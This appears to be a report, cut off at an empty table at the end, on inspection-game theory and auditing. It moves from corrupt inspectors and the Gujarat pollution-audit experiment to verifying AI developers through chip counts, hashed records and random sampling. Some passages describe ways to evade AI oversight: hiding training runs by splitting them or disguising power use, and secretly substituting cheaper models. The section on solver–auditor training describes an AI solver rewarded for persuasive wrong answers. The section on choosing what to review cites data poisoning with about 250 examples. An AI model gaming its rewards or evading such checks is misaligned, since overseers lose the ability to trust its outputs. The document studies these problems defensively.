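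Another remedy is to give the inspector a reward r for each violation reported. Bribery then stops if r plus both sides' expected penalties for bribery is at least equal to the fine. With a fine of 5 and no penalties for bribery, the inspector would have to receive the whole fine. If one bribe in ten is detected and each side then pays a penalty of 10, the expected penalties add up to 2 and a reward of 3 is enough.

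Penalties for bribery can increase violations if the authority uses them alone. In *Corruptible Law Enforcers*, Mookherjee and Png (1995) model a corruptible inspector who monitors a factory's pollution, and find that raising the penalty for corruption may increase pollution. Suppose an inspector cares only about money and values the effort of each visit at 1. If the inspector earns 2.5 in bribes from each violation found, visits are worthwhile when at least 40% of inspectees are violating. Expected penalties of 2 reduce the inspector's net gain per violation to 1.5, so the violation rate in the simultaneous game rises to 67%. Adding a reward of 3 for each reported violation ends the bribery and lowers the violation rate to 33%. Mookherjee and Png conclude that bribes are an inefficient way to motivate inspectors and that society should eliminate them.

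Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, studied the problem more generally, in organizations where a supervisor reports on an agent to a principal. He showed that coalitions between members can reduce both supervision and communication. The principal can write a contract that leaves such a coalition no gain to share, either by rewarding the supervisor for unfavourable reports or by lowering the agent's stake in them. Both approaches have drawbacks. Cutting the fine in the example from 5 to 3 would reduce the reward needed to stop bribery, but would raise the deterrence threshold with an honest inspector from 20% to 33%.

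### The danger of paying by the fine

A reward for reporting violations also gives the inspector a reason to invent them. Suppose the authority discovers one false accusation in ten, takes back the reward and fines the inspector 10. Framing an innocent person then pays whenever the reward exceeds about 1.1. A reward of 3, which was just enough to stop bribery, therefore makes the threat of framing credible. To prevent both bribery and framing, the authority would have to discover at least 23% of false accusations.

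The best reward may leave one kind of corruption in place. In Polinsky and Shavell's main numerical example, the fine is $10,000 and the best reward is $638. Nobody frames the innocent, but violators still pay bribes of about $7,500. If inspectors have less bargaining power and fewer chances to frame people, the best reward rises to $9,600. Bribery stops, but innocent people pay about $9,400 each to avoid false accusations.

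Polinsky and Shavell also find that the authority should not punish extortion. An inspector who can profit from a false accusation will make one if he can't collect money for withholding it, which leaves the victim worse off than paying would. They acknowledge that this may not hold if framing someone takes effort or if some inspectors are bluffing.

In the model of Khalil, Lawarrée and Yun (2006), by contrast, the best design may allow bribery but never extortion, because a bribe at least costs the violator something, while extortion penalizes good behaviour. They argue that the fight against corruption should start with making information "hard", which means requiring inspectors to support their reports with evidence others can verify, such as a sealed water sample that a second laboratory can test. If an inspector can hide such evidence but not forge it, the authority can pay high rewards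 without encouraging false accusations.

### Checking the checkers

Kofman and Lawarree (1993), in *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency*, consider a company whose shareholders can use two kinds of auditor. An internal auditor costs nothing but may collude with the manager, while an external one is costly but never colludes. They show that the best contract may use the external auditor at random.

Suppose a violation earns a firm 1, and an internal auditor sees every violation but will hide it for any bribe that covers the risk. If an external auditor then discovers the violation, the firm pays a fine of 5 and the internal auditor loses 20. When external auditors check a fraction x of firms, hiding a violation costs the firm 5x in expected fines and a bribe of at least 20x. Violations therefore stop being profitable when x reaches 1/25, or 4%. Without the internal auditor, external audits would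 have to reach 20% of firms.

The internal auditor helps only because it has something to lose. Otherwise, external audits would again have to reach 20%. Khalil and Lawarree (2006) find that when the principal can't commit to auditing, an auditor whose independence is easily compromised can be useless, even with very severe penalties for fraud.

External audits at 4% deter deliberate violations, but some violations happen by accident, and the authority may want honest reports of those too. The firm would pay up to 5 to hide one, so the external audit rate would have to reach 5/25, or 20%. If the fine rises to 10, the required rate rises to 10/30, or 33%. Similarly, Kofman and Lawarree find that a harsher punishment for the manager increases the bribe the manager may offer, and so the cost of preventing collusion. Maximum deterrence is therefore not the best policy in their model, even if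 punishments have no limit.

Somebody may also have to check the external auditors. Each added layer of inspectors reduces the number of checks that a trustworthy person has to make, so the chain doesn't have to be endless. For 1,000 firms in the example, a trustworthy person has to make 200 checks without internal auditors and 40 with them. If the people making those 40 checks were also corruptible and each stood to lose 20, about 22 further checks by somebody trustworthy would be enough. Another layer would reduce the number only to about 15. The chain can stop once the remaining checks are few enough for senior officials to make themselves, or for people who want the truth for their own reasons, such as residents downstream of a factory.

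But once an internal auditor has hidden a violation, the firm and the auditor together would pay up to 25, five times the original fine, to silence the person who rechecks the auditor's work. That person must therefore be much harder to bribe than the auditor.

### The Gujarat audit experiment

The best field evidence on these remedies comes from Gujarat, where a court introduced environmental audits by private firms in 1996. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to measure the plant's pollution three times a year and report to the state regulator. The rules limited how many plants an audit team could take on and how many consecutive years a firm could audit the same plant. The regulator could also ban auditors who filed false reports.

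Few people trusted the audit reports. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors presumably skipped some of the measurements.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to change the system for about half of 473 plants in two industrial regions in 2009 and 2010, choosing the plants at random. The reform had four parts:

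1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool paid auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees per plant, enough to cover a proper audit and a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to recheck a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically within about ten days.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the rechecks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

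Near the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked a sample of plants under the old system. For airborne particles, auditors there had reported 93% of readings as within the legal limit, but 59% of the rechecks were above it. The auditors had reported 73% of readings as just under the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, but only 19% of the rechecks fell in that range. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

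The reform reduced such false reports by about 80%. The same audit firms reported more honestly at plants under the new system than at plants under the old one, so the improvement did not come simply from choosing more honest firms. Some false reporting remained, as auditors at the reformed plants still placed 39% of particle readings just under the limit, compared with 14% in the rechecks.

Plants also responded to the reform by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants under the old system. The reduction was mostly in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. It partly reflects a few extremely high readings at plants under the old system, and capping those readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The share of readings within the limits barely changed.

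The regulator's penalties help explain this. When its own inspectors found pollution up to 1.5 times the limit, fewer than 10% of its responses were closure notices or orders to cut off a plant's utilities, compared with more than 70% when pollution was above ten times the limit. More honest reports therefore gave the worst polluters a strong reason to clean up, but had little effect on the incentives of plants slightly over the limit.

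The experiment tested the four parts as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution at the reformed plants jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but this comparison was not randomized. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts reinforce each other. An auditor who faced no rechecks could keep the higher fee or pass some of it back to the plant, and a reputation for leniency would still attract clients without outside assignment.

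By a tentative estimate, the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought $7,300 in benefits, mostly from lower pollution. The effect could fade if the people who recheck the audits began to collude with the auditors.

### Dependence without a bribe

An auditor can become biased without taking a bribe, because the firm it audits is also its customer. Suppose a client is worth 10 to an auditor in future fees, and an unfavourable report would drive the client away half the time. Reporting honestly that the client has failed then costs the auditor 5 on average, as much as turning down a bribe of 5, but laws against bribery don't apply because the fees are legal. The bias may also be unconscious. Duflo and colleagues cite work by Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to remain impartial when deeply involved in a client's interests.

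Credit ratings offer some evidence from finance. Griffin and Tang compared two teams at one rating agency that judged the same kind of complex debt. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the team closer to the business side, and the gap between their assessments predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. Neither study randomized who paid, so other differences between the teams or agencies could explain part of the gap.

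Reforms in the United States have mostly left the client in charge of hiring. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 set up a body that decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and sets fines. It also restricted the other services that auditors can sell to the companies they audit. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, supported making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not require it. In 2008 New York's attorney general reached an agreement that rating agencies would be paid upfront, which makes it harder for a client to pay only for a favourable rating, although the client could still take its next job elsewhere. In 2013 Duflo and colleagues knew of no market in which somebody other than the audited party hired the auditor.

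### When few auditors are competent

Gujarat had between 34 and 42 audit firms to choose from during the experiment, but if only three firms can do the work, random assignment provides little surprise because a company can cultivate all three. Mandatory rotation is also weak with so few firms, since an auditor that leaves a client will soon be back. Assignment by an outside body still prevents a client from dismissing an auditor for an unfavourable report. Where auditors need time to learn a client's books, Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year.

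A ban is a weak threat when there are only three auditors, because banning one would remove a third of the regulator's auditing capacity. Fines and accuracy bonuses avoid this problem. Paying auditors from a common pool works with any number of auditors, provided the fee covers the cost of a proper audit.

Rechecks are harder to arrange, because auditors who recheck each other could trade favours. The Gujarat experiment avoided this by using colleges that never audited the plants. A recheck can also be much narrower than an audit, so someone who couldn't audit a whole plant may still be able to test one sealed sample. This makes hard evidence especially valuable where expertise is scarce.

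Having few auditors may have one advantage, because each has a valuable reputation to protect. Duflo and colleagues think concentrated markets give auditors better incentives, even when clients hire them. But they add that recent US experience suggests reputation is not enough without oversight, even in very concentrated markets.

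## Game models of auditing AI developers

Modelling an audit of an AI developer as an inspection game requires specifying the rule, what the auditor can observe, what the developer gains by breaking the rule, and the sanction. The table compares four published models on these points.

| Subject | Rule | What the auditor observes | Gain from a violation | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Deleting personal data** | Remove a user's data from a trained model on request | Imperfect statistical tests of the model | A more accurate model | A fine and an order to delete properly |
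| **Paid use of a model** | Run the model the customer paid for | Repeats of some queries | Lower computing costs | Loss of part of a deposit |
| **Racing to market** | Take safety precautions | Unsafe work, if the auditor has good tools | An earlier launch | A forced slowdown |
| **Training an AI system** | Answer correctly or not at all | The answer | Reward for a persuasive wrong answer | A lower reward |

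Suppose that breaking a rule would earn a developer $1 billion, and that getting caught would cost it $50 million net. The deterrence threshold g/(g + F) is then about 95%. Only a few companies train the largest models, so an auditor could inspect all of them. The quality of inspections would then matter more than their frequency, because each inspection would still have to detect an existing violation about 95% of the time.

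### Training runs that nobody reports

A rule might require developers or cloud providers to report every training run that uses more than a certain amount of computing. In 2025, Moon, Vedula, Geneson and Bar-on of RAND, a US research institute, published a game-theoretic model of such rules. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the model shows that a developer could in theory have hidden the training of BLOOM, a large language model, by splitting it into many runs too small to report. An auditor that learns of training only from these reports would never inspect those runs, so no penalty could deter the violation. The IAEA faces the same problem with undeclared plants.

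The result matters most if nobody combines the records of different providers. Seferis and Fist argue that an authority could detect runs divided among providers if the providers reported large jobs to a central body. Detection would become harder if developers no longer needed big data centres. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites start-ups that have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on computers spread across continents.

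An auditor could also look for training without relying on anyone's reports. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a meter that detects the rhythm of training in a data centre's power use. With a false alarm probability of 1%, it detected at least 96% of runs that the operator did not disguise. The most effective of eight disguises hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a whole day the meter detected at least 87% of such runs, with a false alarm probability of 0.1%. With g = 1, F = 4 and e = 1, as in the plutonium example, an 87% detection rate is enough to deter violations if the auditor meters about 23% of data centres at random, compared with 20% for a perfect meter. In small-scale training, the disguise also multiplied the computing needed by about two or more, which would reduce the gain from hiding.

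### Deleting personal data from a model

Deleting a person's record from a database does not remove the record's influence on a model already trained on it. Machine unlearning is meant to remove that influence without retraining the model from scratch, but it usually makes the model less accurate. *Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) models an operator that chooses how thoroughly to unlearn and an auditor that chooses how many tests to run.

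The operator's choice is a number ε. At ε = 0, the model is statistically indistinguishable from one that never saw the data, apart from a tiny allowance for failure. A larger ε means that more of a trace remains. The auditor runs m tests at a cost of c each and fines the operator f if any test finds a trace. If false alarms are negligible, a single test misses with probability e^(−ε), so the chance of detection is

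1 − e^(−mε).

The operator loses K/ε in accuracy, where K grows with the square of the share of the data it has to delete. If caught, it pays the fine and has to unlearn again to a minimum standard ε₀.

Lin and colleagues prove that the simultaneous game has exactly one equilibrium. The auditor keeps the fines and adds tests until another would cost as much as it brings in, which gives m = ln(fε/c)/ε. The operator's ε solves

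[(f + K/ε₀)ε − K] ln(fε/c) = K.

The table gives the equilibrium for values from the paper's simulations: c = 1, f = 20, ε₀ = 0.1, and K equal to 2,000 times the square of the share to delete.

| Share of data to delete | ε | Average number of tests | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2%** | 0.084 | 6.2 | 40% |
| **5%** | 0.141 | 7.4 | 64% |
| **25%** | 0.176 | 7.1 | 72% |

When people request more deletions, thorough unlearning reduces the model's accuracy more, so the operator unlearns less thoroughly. Poor unlearning is easier to detect, and eventually the auditor can run fewer tests and still catch more violations, though the reduction in testing is small here. Lin and colleagues point out that China, which has steep fines and probably many deletion requests, required less frequent data audits in 2025, but a government could have many other reasons for that.

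In the case with 2% of the data, the operator unlearns more thoroughly than the standard of 0.1 requires, yet the auditor fines it 40% of the time. This flaw in the model arises because the detection formula does not include the standard, so an operator must remove every trace to be sure of passing.

The formula also assumes that each test is as powerful as the theory allows and that the tests' errors are independent. At an ε of 0.141, one test catches the operator 13% of the time, and repeating it raises the detection rate to 64%. If every test made the same mistake about the same model, repetition would raise the rate little. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that errors may be correlated in practice.

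An auditor that announces the number of tests in advance does better than one that keeps it secret, as in other models of inspector leadership. But this auditor earns money from fines, so it may commit to fewer tests. If it gives equal weight to net revenue and to reducing ε, and 5% of the data must be deleted, it would announce about 4.6 tests instead of the 7.4 it would run if it kept the number secret, and ε would rise from 0.141 to 0.165. Only an auditor that cared much more about deletion than revenue would use the announcement to improve compliance.

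The experiment behind these numbers used a classifier with 7,850 parameters, trained on 1,000 images of handwritten digits. It measured how accuracy changes with ε, and Lin and colleagues then calculated how the operator and the auditor would behave.

### Repeated checks on paid AI services

A customer who pays for answers from a large language model cannot easily tell which model produced them. The provider can save money by using a cheaper one. In some blockchain-based services, the provider puts down a deposit S, and a verifier repeats a random share p of the queries on the promised model. A provider caught cheating loses a fraction k of its deposit. Designers commonly check that the expected penalty, pkS, is at least as large as the saving, g.

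Shang, Yu and Chen (2026), in *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference*, show that this condition can fail when the provider cheats again and again. Each penalty leaves a smaller deposit to lose next time, while the saving stays the same. If the provider gives the next day a weight of δ relative to today, cheating every day is unprofitable only if

pkS ≥ g[1 + δpk/(1 − δ)].

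With p = 0.2, k = 0.5 and δ = 0.95, the deposit has to be 29 times the daily saving instead of 10. The difference is much smaller at the low audit rates typical of real services. With p = 0.01 and k = 0.2, the deposit has to be only about 4% larger. The service could confiscate the whole deposit and expel the provider, but then a single false alarm would ruin an honest provider.

Shang and colleagues instead propose enforcement that depends on the provider's history. The verifier checks more often after suspicious signs, such as unusual response times or answers that differ from other providers'. A bad record also raises the penalty, and the deposit remains at risk for a while after the provider asks to leave.

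In their main comparison, the deposit is only 1.2 times the daily saving, and no uniform audit rate can deter cheating. With δ = 0.95, they calculate that their scheme works with a baseline audit rate of 14.5%, but would need 37% if the audit rate did not respond to suspicious signs.

That calculation assumes the deposit stays at its original size, which seems to me a serious gap. A provider can't lose more than it deposited. If it cheated for two days, it would save about 2 and lose at most 1.2, so it would come out ahead under any audit rule unless it had to top up the deposit or lost future business. In simulations that deliberately used weak initial penalties, the strongest cheating strategies still raised profits by 6% to 9%. With higher initial penalties, they gained nothing or lost money.

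The evidence for the suspicious signs is better, because Shang and colleagues measured them on real models. They mixed answers from cheaper models into those of Qwen2.5 models with up to 14 billion parameters. In all nine pairings, the signal grew with the share of substituted answers, and grew fastest at first, as their theory requires. But they made the substitutions themselves and, unlike a dishonest provider, did not try to avoid detection.

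### Paying for good auditors

Testing the most advanced AI systems takes costly tools and scarce staff, so a government may have to pay private auditors to invest in them, even though it cannot tell a good auditor from a poor one. Bova et al. (2024), in *Both eyes open*, model this problem with 50 auditors and 50 AI companies. A good auditor detects 60% of unsafe companies but earns 1 unit less than a poor auditor, which detects none. Each company sees how good its auditor is and then decides whether to take safety precautions. A company that skips them can reach the market sooner, unless the auditor catches it and makes it slow down.

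The government could pay auditors a bounty for each unsafe company they catch, or it could pay every auditor and take the money back from those that miss a violation. The table shows an auditor's payoff when either payment is 1.2 and companies take precautions only if the auditor is good.

| | Bounty | Payment with recovery |
|---|---|---|
| **Good auditor, company complies** | −1 | 0.2 |
| **Poor auditor, company violates** | 0 | 0 |

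Raising the bounty would not help. A bonus for catching violators did reduce violations in the simultaneous game, but here companies can see whether an auditor is good. Good auditors therefore deter violations and don't earn the bounties that would have paid for their tools. Bova et al. call the bounty an "adversarial incentive" and recommend the other scheme, which they call "vigilant". It makes good auditing worthwhile once the payment exceeds 1, the extra cost of good auditing.

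In the simulations, companies and auditors imitate more successful peers, and some poor-quality auditors persist even under the vigilant scheme. If companies happen to comply regardless of who audits them, a poor auditor gets the full payoff of 1.2 and a good one gets only 0.2. Auditors then stop investing, and unsafe conduct can return.

If companies break the rules no matter who audits them, good auditors also lose payments because they miss some violations. By the paper's formula, the payment would then have to exceed about 2.8 to make good auditing worthwhile. Bova et al. warn that very high payments would also slow down companies whose work carries little risk.

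The scheme depends on the government finding out when an auditor has missed a violation, which always happens in the model. If the government discovered only a quarter of missed violations, a poor auditor would expect to keep three-quarters of its payment, and the payment would have to exceed 4. The scheme also works less well with 10 AI companies than with 50, and the market for the most advanced systems looks more like the 10-company case.

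### Choosing what to review

Kim and colleagues propose using Stackelberg security games to allocate AI oversight. In these games, a defender commits to random checks and an attacker then picks a target, as in the hospital model of Blocki and colleagues. The defender, who may be an auditor or the developer itself, could use the games to help decide which training data to recheck, which uses of a model to test and which model to trust with each task. The attacker may represent a dishonest data worker, a malicious user or the worst possible failure.

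There is evidence that about 250 corrupted training examples can affect a model even when the dataset is very large. A random check of 1% of the data would have about a 92% chance of including at least one of the 250, but the reviewer would also have to recognize it as corrupted.

Treating accidental failures as if an attacker chose them is harder to justify. Suppose one reviewer can cover either medicine, where a missed failure causes a loss of 9, or coding, where it causes a loss of 3. Against an attacker, the reviewer should cover medicine 75% of the time, which makes the expected loss 2.25 in either area. If failures are accidents and ten times as common in coding, the reviewer should always cover coding. A reviewer who followed the security game's strategy would cover the wrong area three times out of four. An auditor that does not know how common each failure is has a better reason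 to prepare for the worst case.

The proposal does not yet offer a tested policy. Kim and colleagues say the problems still to solve include measuring the harm from rare failures and combining human and AI reviewers that make different mistakes.

### When both players are AI systems

In the solver–auditor game of Agarwal and colleagues, both players are AI systems in training. Let g be the solver's gain from a persuasive wrong answer, and D the difference between its reward for a correct answer and for a wrong one that the auditor catches. The auditor earns R for catching a wrong answer, pays c for each audit and loses h if it flags a correct answer. In the mixed equilibrium,

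p = g/D and q = (c + h)/(R + h).

The penalty paradox holds because q does not depend on D. Someone training these two systems can set nearly all their rewards, whereas a government can't change most of a company's payoffs.

In the main experiment, the solver either wrote a Python program or declined, and the auditor could write a test to expose a fault. The 52% reduction in false answers came from a controller that chose among eight sets of rewards during training. By the end, 29% of all responses were wrong programs, compared with about 60% when the rewards were fixed or the solver trained alone.

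On 400 tasks from another benchmark, 57% of responses were wrong programs, compared with 84% under a simple fixed reward. However, the solver declined so many tasks that it solved fewer overall. Agarwal and colleagues trained each method only once, so some of the difference may be due to chance. They also had ready-made tests of whether a program worked, which an auditor checking a developer's safety precautions would rarely have.

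### What is new and what has evidence

Several of these results have counterparts in older models. Announcing the number of unlearning tests helps the auditor for much the same reason that commitment helped Maschler's inspector. A bounty fails when everyone complies, as it would for a tax manager paid only for uncovering evasion. The more frequent checks on a suspicious provider resemble Harrington's treatment of polluters, although Harrington's agency relied on proven violations.

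The newer results come from features that the older models lacked. A deposit that shrinks with each penalty weakens deterrence over time. If a company can see how good its auditor is, the auditor can lose its incentive to do good work. In training, the designer can change both players' rewards during the game.

The solver–auditor experiment is the only one in which both sides responded to each other, and its players were AI systems rather than companies. The other studies measured a small classifier's accuracy and signs that a provider has switched models, which bear on what a violator might gain or what an auditor might observe. None of these studies observed a real developer deciding whether to break a rule, or estimated what a violation would be worth to one. The game models are therefore more useful for spotting a badly designed incentive than for setting an audit rate.

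Paid AI services may be the easiest place for a field test. Researchers could randomly vary how often a verifier repeats each provider's queries and see whether more frequent checks make providers less likely to substitute cheaper models.

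## Random checks in AI verification proposals and current law

An inspector needs a list to draw from to make random checks. A hospital auditor uses an access log, and the IAEA uses an inventory of containers. Proposals for verifying what AI developers do rely on two such lists, one of the chips in declared data centres and one of the records of what those chips have computed.

### Counting chips

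Training an advanced AI model takes thousands of specialized chips, and inspectors can count chips more easily than data or algorithms. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose that international inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to show that none leave. They think this could begin immediately if governments allowed the visits. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose checking the location and owner of a random sample of chips at every stage from manufacture to destruction.

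The IAEA's sampling formula for containers of plutonium also works for racks of chips. Suppose a data centre declares 1,000 racks but has secretly emptied 50 of them to equip another site. An inspector who opens 46 racks at random has at least a 90% chance of finding an empty one. As with the containers, long notice would let the operator put the chips back before the inspection. Cameras that record chips entering and leaving would make the count less dependent on surprise.

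### Records that the developer cannot change later

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes random sampling to check what chips are being used for, since counting them does not show this. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model in its memory, and the developer would keep records showing how training had produced that model. An inspector would later pick chips at random and ask the developer to account for their snapshots.

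The method depends on hashes, which are short codes computed from files. Any change to a file changes its hash, but the hash does not reveal the file's contents, so a developer can hand over hashes to commit to its records without disclosing them. Operators of nuclear fuel plants do something similar when they file reports before knowing whether an inspector will come.

Sampling of this kind works about equally well against short and long violations. Suppose a developer with 100,000 chips hides a training run that uses 1,000 chips for a year, and an inspector checks 25 random chips each month. If every check reveals what the chip did that month, the inspector has a 95% chance of finding the run within the year. If the developer instead does the same run in a single month on 12,000 chips, the chance is 96%.

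Shavit's plan relies on software inside the chips. A later design from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit organization, avoids this, because two rival states are unlikely to trust the same chip. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, describes a system that works roughly as follows:

1. Devices on the network cables copy the traffic entering and leaving a group of AI servers and compute hashes of it. Only the hashes go to the inspector.
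2. The developer keeps the original data and lists what each part contains.
3. The inspector later chooses hashes at random, and the developer supplies the matching data to an isolated set of computers inside its own data centre.
4. Computers belonging to each side check the data against the hashes, repeat the computation and look for forbidden uses.
5. A result leaves the isolated computers only if they agree on it.

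A developer that cannot produce data to match a hash fails the check. If the repeated computation gives a different answer, the two sides have to investigate, since a fault could also cause the mismatch. The design is a working draft, and nobody has built the whole system.

*SciCheck* (2026) re-runs random segments of a training run and compares the results with the developer's records. If 10% of the segments are fabricated, 29 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one. In tests with ten checks, the checks missed every fabricated segment in 47% of trials, compared with 30% by exact calculation. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes similar checks for customers who pay a company to train or run a model. If 100 of 1,000 blocks of computation have been altered, a customer who checks ten at random has a 65% chance of detecting it.

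### What 3,000 checks can show

If a share x of the records is false and the inspector checks n of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − x)ⁿ.

With x = 0.1% and n = 3,000, the chance of missing every false record is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the inspector finds at least one about 95% of the time. The table gives the chance of detection that Cankaya calculated for other sample sizes.

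| Records checked | 1% of records false | 0.1% of records false |
|---|---|---|
| **100** | 63% | 10% |
| **300** | 95% | 26% |
| **1,000** | over 99.9% | 63% |
| **3,000** | nearly 100% | 95% |

The formula does not include the total number of records, so 3,000 checks are as informative about a billion records as about a million. This makes sampling attractive for AI, where a large company may answer billions of requests a day. But even a low rate of violations can mean many forbidden requests. In one of Cankaya's examples, a fleet of chips handles about 17 billion requests a day. An inspector that checks about 11,000 of them and finds nothing wrong can be 95% confident that no more than 0.028% broke the rules, but 0.028% is almost 5 million requests.

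The result depends on three assumptions. The first is that the records are complete, because a computation missing from them cannot be selected for a check. If one computation in 1,000 breaks the rules but the records leave out nine-tenths of those, only about one record in 10,000 is false. The chance that 3,000 checks find a false record then falls from 95% to 26%.

The draws also have to be independent, and the developer must not be able to predict them. Suppose an inspector with a million records saves effort by picking 30 blocks of 100 consecutive records. That is still 3,000 records, but if the 1,000 false ones fill ten blocks, the inspector has only a 3% chance of finding any of them.

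Finally, a check may fail to recognize a false record. If checks miss half of the false records they examine, 3,000 checks detect the violation with a probability of 78%, and about 6,000 are needed to restore it to 95%. Baker and colleagues warn that some falsified training records would contain discrepancies at only a few points, which a random sample would probably miss. They favour also running a test that needs little computation on every segment. Repeating a computation shows only that the developer described it correctly. Whether a correctly described request was a forbidden use of the model may be a matter of judgement, and the person or program judging it can be wrong.

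False alarms also limit the number of checks. If a hardware fault spoils one honest record in 1,000, an honest developer has a 95% chance of failing at least one of 3,000 checks, the same as a dishonest developer with perfect hardware. Some proposed tests have a higher error rate. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) compares the electric current a chip draws with the pattern expected from its declared work. On two test runs, the false-alarm rate was 0.6%, which would mean about 18 false alarms in 3,000 independent checks. The test also failed to separate declared work completely from a hidden task running alongside it. Cankaya wants the two sides to agree beforehand on an investigation that can establish whether a mismatch came from an error or from cheating. Without one, a cheat could blame every mismatch on the equipment.

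### Declared and undeclared computing

Sampling records cannot reveal an undeclared data centre. Three long reports on AI agreements treat finding such sites as a separate problem: those by Scher and Thiergart and by Baker and colleagues, and the University of Oxford-led *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues.

| | Checking declared computing | Finding undeclared computing | Readiness |
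|---|---|---|---|
| **Scher and Thiergart** | Re-run part of the declared work in a data centre both sides trust | Track chips through the supply chain | Inspections could start now, but most other methods need years of research |
| **Baker and colleagues** | Re-run random segments, and analyse network traffic or records made by the chips | Account for chip use at known sites, trace chips, and use whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Methods based on staff could come first, while technical ones can probably be evaded without more research |
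| **Harack and colleagues** | Install verification hardware and build a data centre that both sides have verified | Use satellite images and intelligence to learn the broad shape of a state's activities | Rules on computing in data centres are not verifiable today, but probably would be after a few years of serious effort |

The reports agree that verification should start with the physical chips. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret buildings, because few companies make the chips and developers can increasingly spread training over many sites. Harack and colleagues also assume that training across many small data centres will become practical, so an agreement would have to cover small sites as well as large ones.

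At known sites, inspectors can add up the declared work and check whether it accounts for all the computing the chips could have done. Even a small error could hide a violation. Baker and colleagues define large-scale computing as the use of thousands of AI chips for several months. If inspectors can account for 95% of what a site with 100,000 chips has done, the remaining 5% equals the output of 5,000 chips, enough for a violation on that scale. Better measurements would help, but the share of a chip's capacity in use can range from below 1% to around 90%, and inspectors cannot determine that share from electricity use alone.

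People are another source of information about hidden sites. By Baker and colleagues' count, OpenAI named 287 of its own contributors to GPT-4, released in 2023, and Google DeepMind named 1,254 for Gemini. A large secret project would also need builders and technicians, any of whom might talk. This source would be less useful if a state could run the project with a few closely watched people, or if AI systems took over much of the engineering.

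### What past treaties suggest

The Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University published three short studies of what negotiators of AI agreements might learn from earlier inspection regimes. All three came from a two-day research sprint in April 2026 that used the centre's data on arms control agreements.

In *Who Watches?*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues looked at 99 verification mechanisms. In treaties between two states, the parties did their own inspecting in 58 of 61 cases. Treaties with more members used an international body almost half the time. Such bodies ran only about a fifth of all the mechanisms but carried out 9 of the 13 challenge inspections in the data.

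Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, found that international bodies used remote monitoring eight or nine times as often as states that inspected each other. They recommend continuously monitoring compliance with an AI treaty using data such as electricity use and chip exports, with site visits as a backstop. An unusual reading would automatically trigger a visit, so no government would have to accuse another. Random selection would also reach sites where monitoring had found nothing unusual.

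In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 for the strength of their verification. START I, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, scored highest, at about 59, while the Biological Weapons Convention scored about 19. Treaties on more dangerous weapons scored only 14 points higher on average than the others, and Wan and colleagues think politics explains the exceptions. They chose the weights for the score's six variables themselves, and none of the variables measures whether inspections were random.

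These studies are a rough guide to what governments have been willing to accept. They describe treaty provisions, not whether those provisions caught or deterred anyone.

### Laws and promises in 2026

The European Union's AI Act has the largest fines among the rules considered here. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also demand documents. If these are insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a serious risk, it can evaluate a model itself or through independent experts. The Act does not set up a programme of random or unannounced evaluations.

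California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents. It does not require audits, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation. California also passed laws in 2026 on verification organizations. Rules of this kind can make auditors more independent without changing how likely a given record is to be checked.

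Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. Developers can prepare for scheduled checks like these, which therefore work best against lasting violations. Auditors could still use random selection within a scheduled audit. If a developer had already committed to its records, an auditor who checked 300 of them at random would have a 95% chance of finding a violation that affected 1% of all the records.

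Other arrangements are voluntary. In September 2026, the Associated Press reported that six large technology companies had signed a White House accord on internal controls, external auditors and board committees. The accord is not legally enforceable, and none of these measures is itself a random check. The same month, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, committed his company to accepting embedded evaluators, outsiders who would work inside the company continuously instead of visiting occasionally. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

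### How likely detection has to be

If the developer pays the EU's maximum fine and also loses whatever it gained from the breach, F is 3% of turnover. By the formula g/(g + F), deterring a breach worth 1% of turnover requires a detection probability of at least 1/(1 + 3), or 25%. Deterring a breach worth 3% requires at least 3/(3 + 3), or 50%.

The next table shows how these thresholds change if the developer keeps the gain or pays less than the maximum.

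| | Breach worth 1% of turnover | Breach worth 3% of turnover |
|---|---|---|
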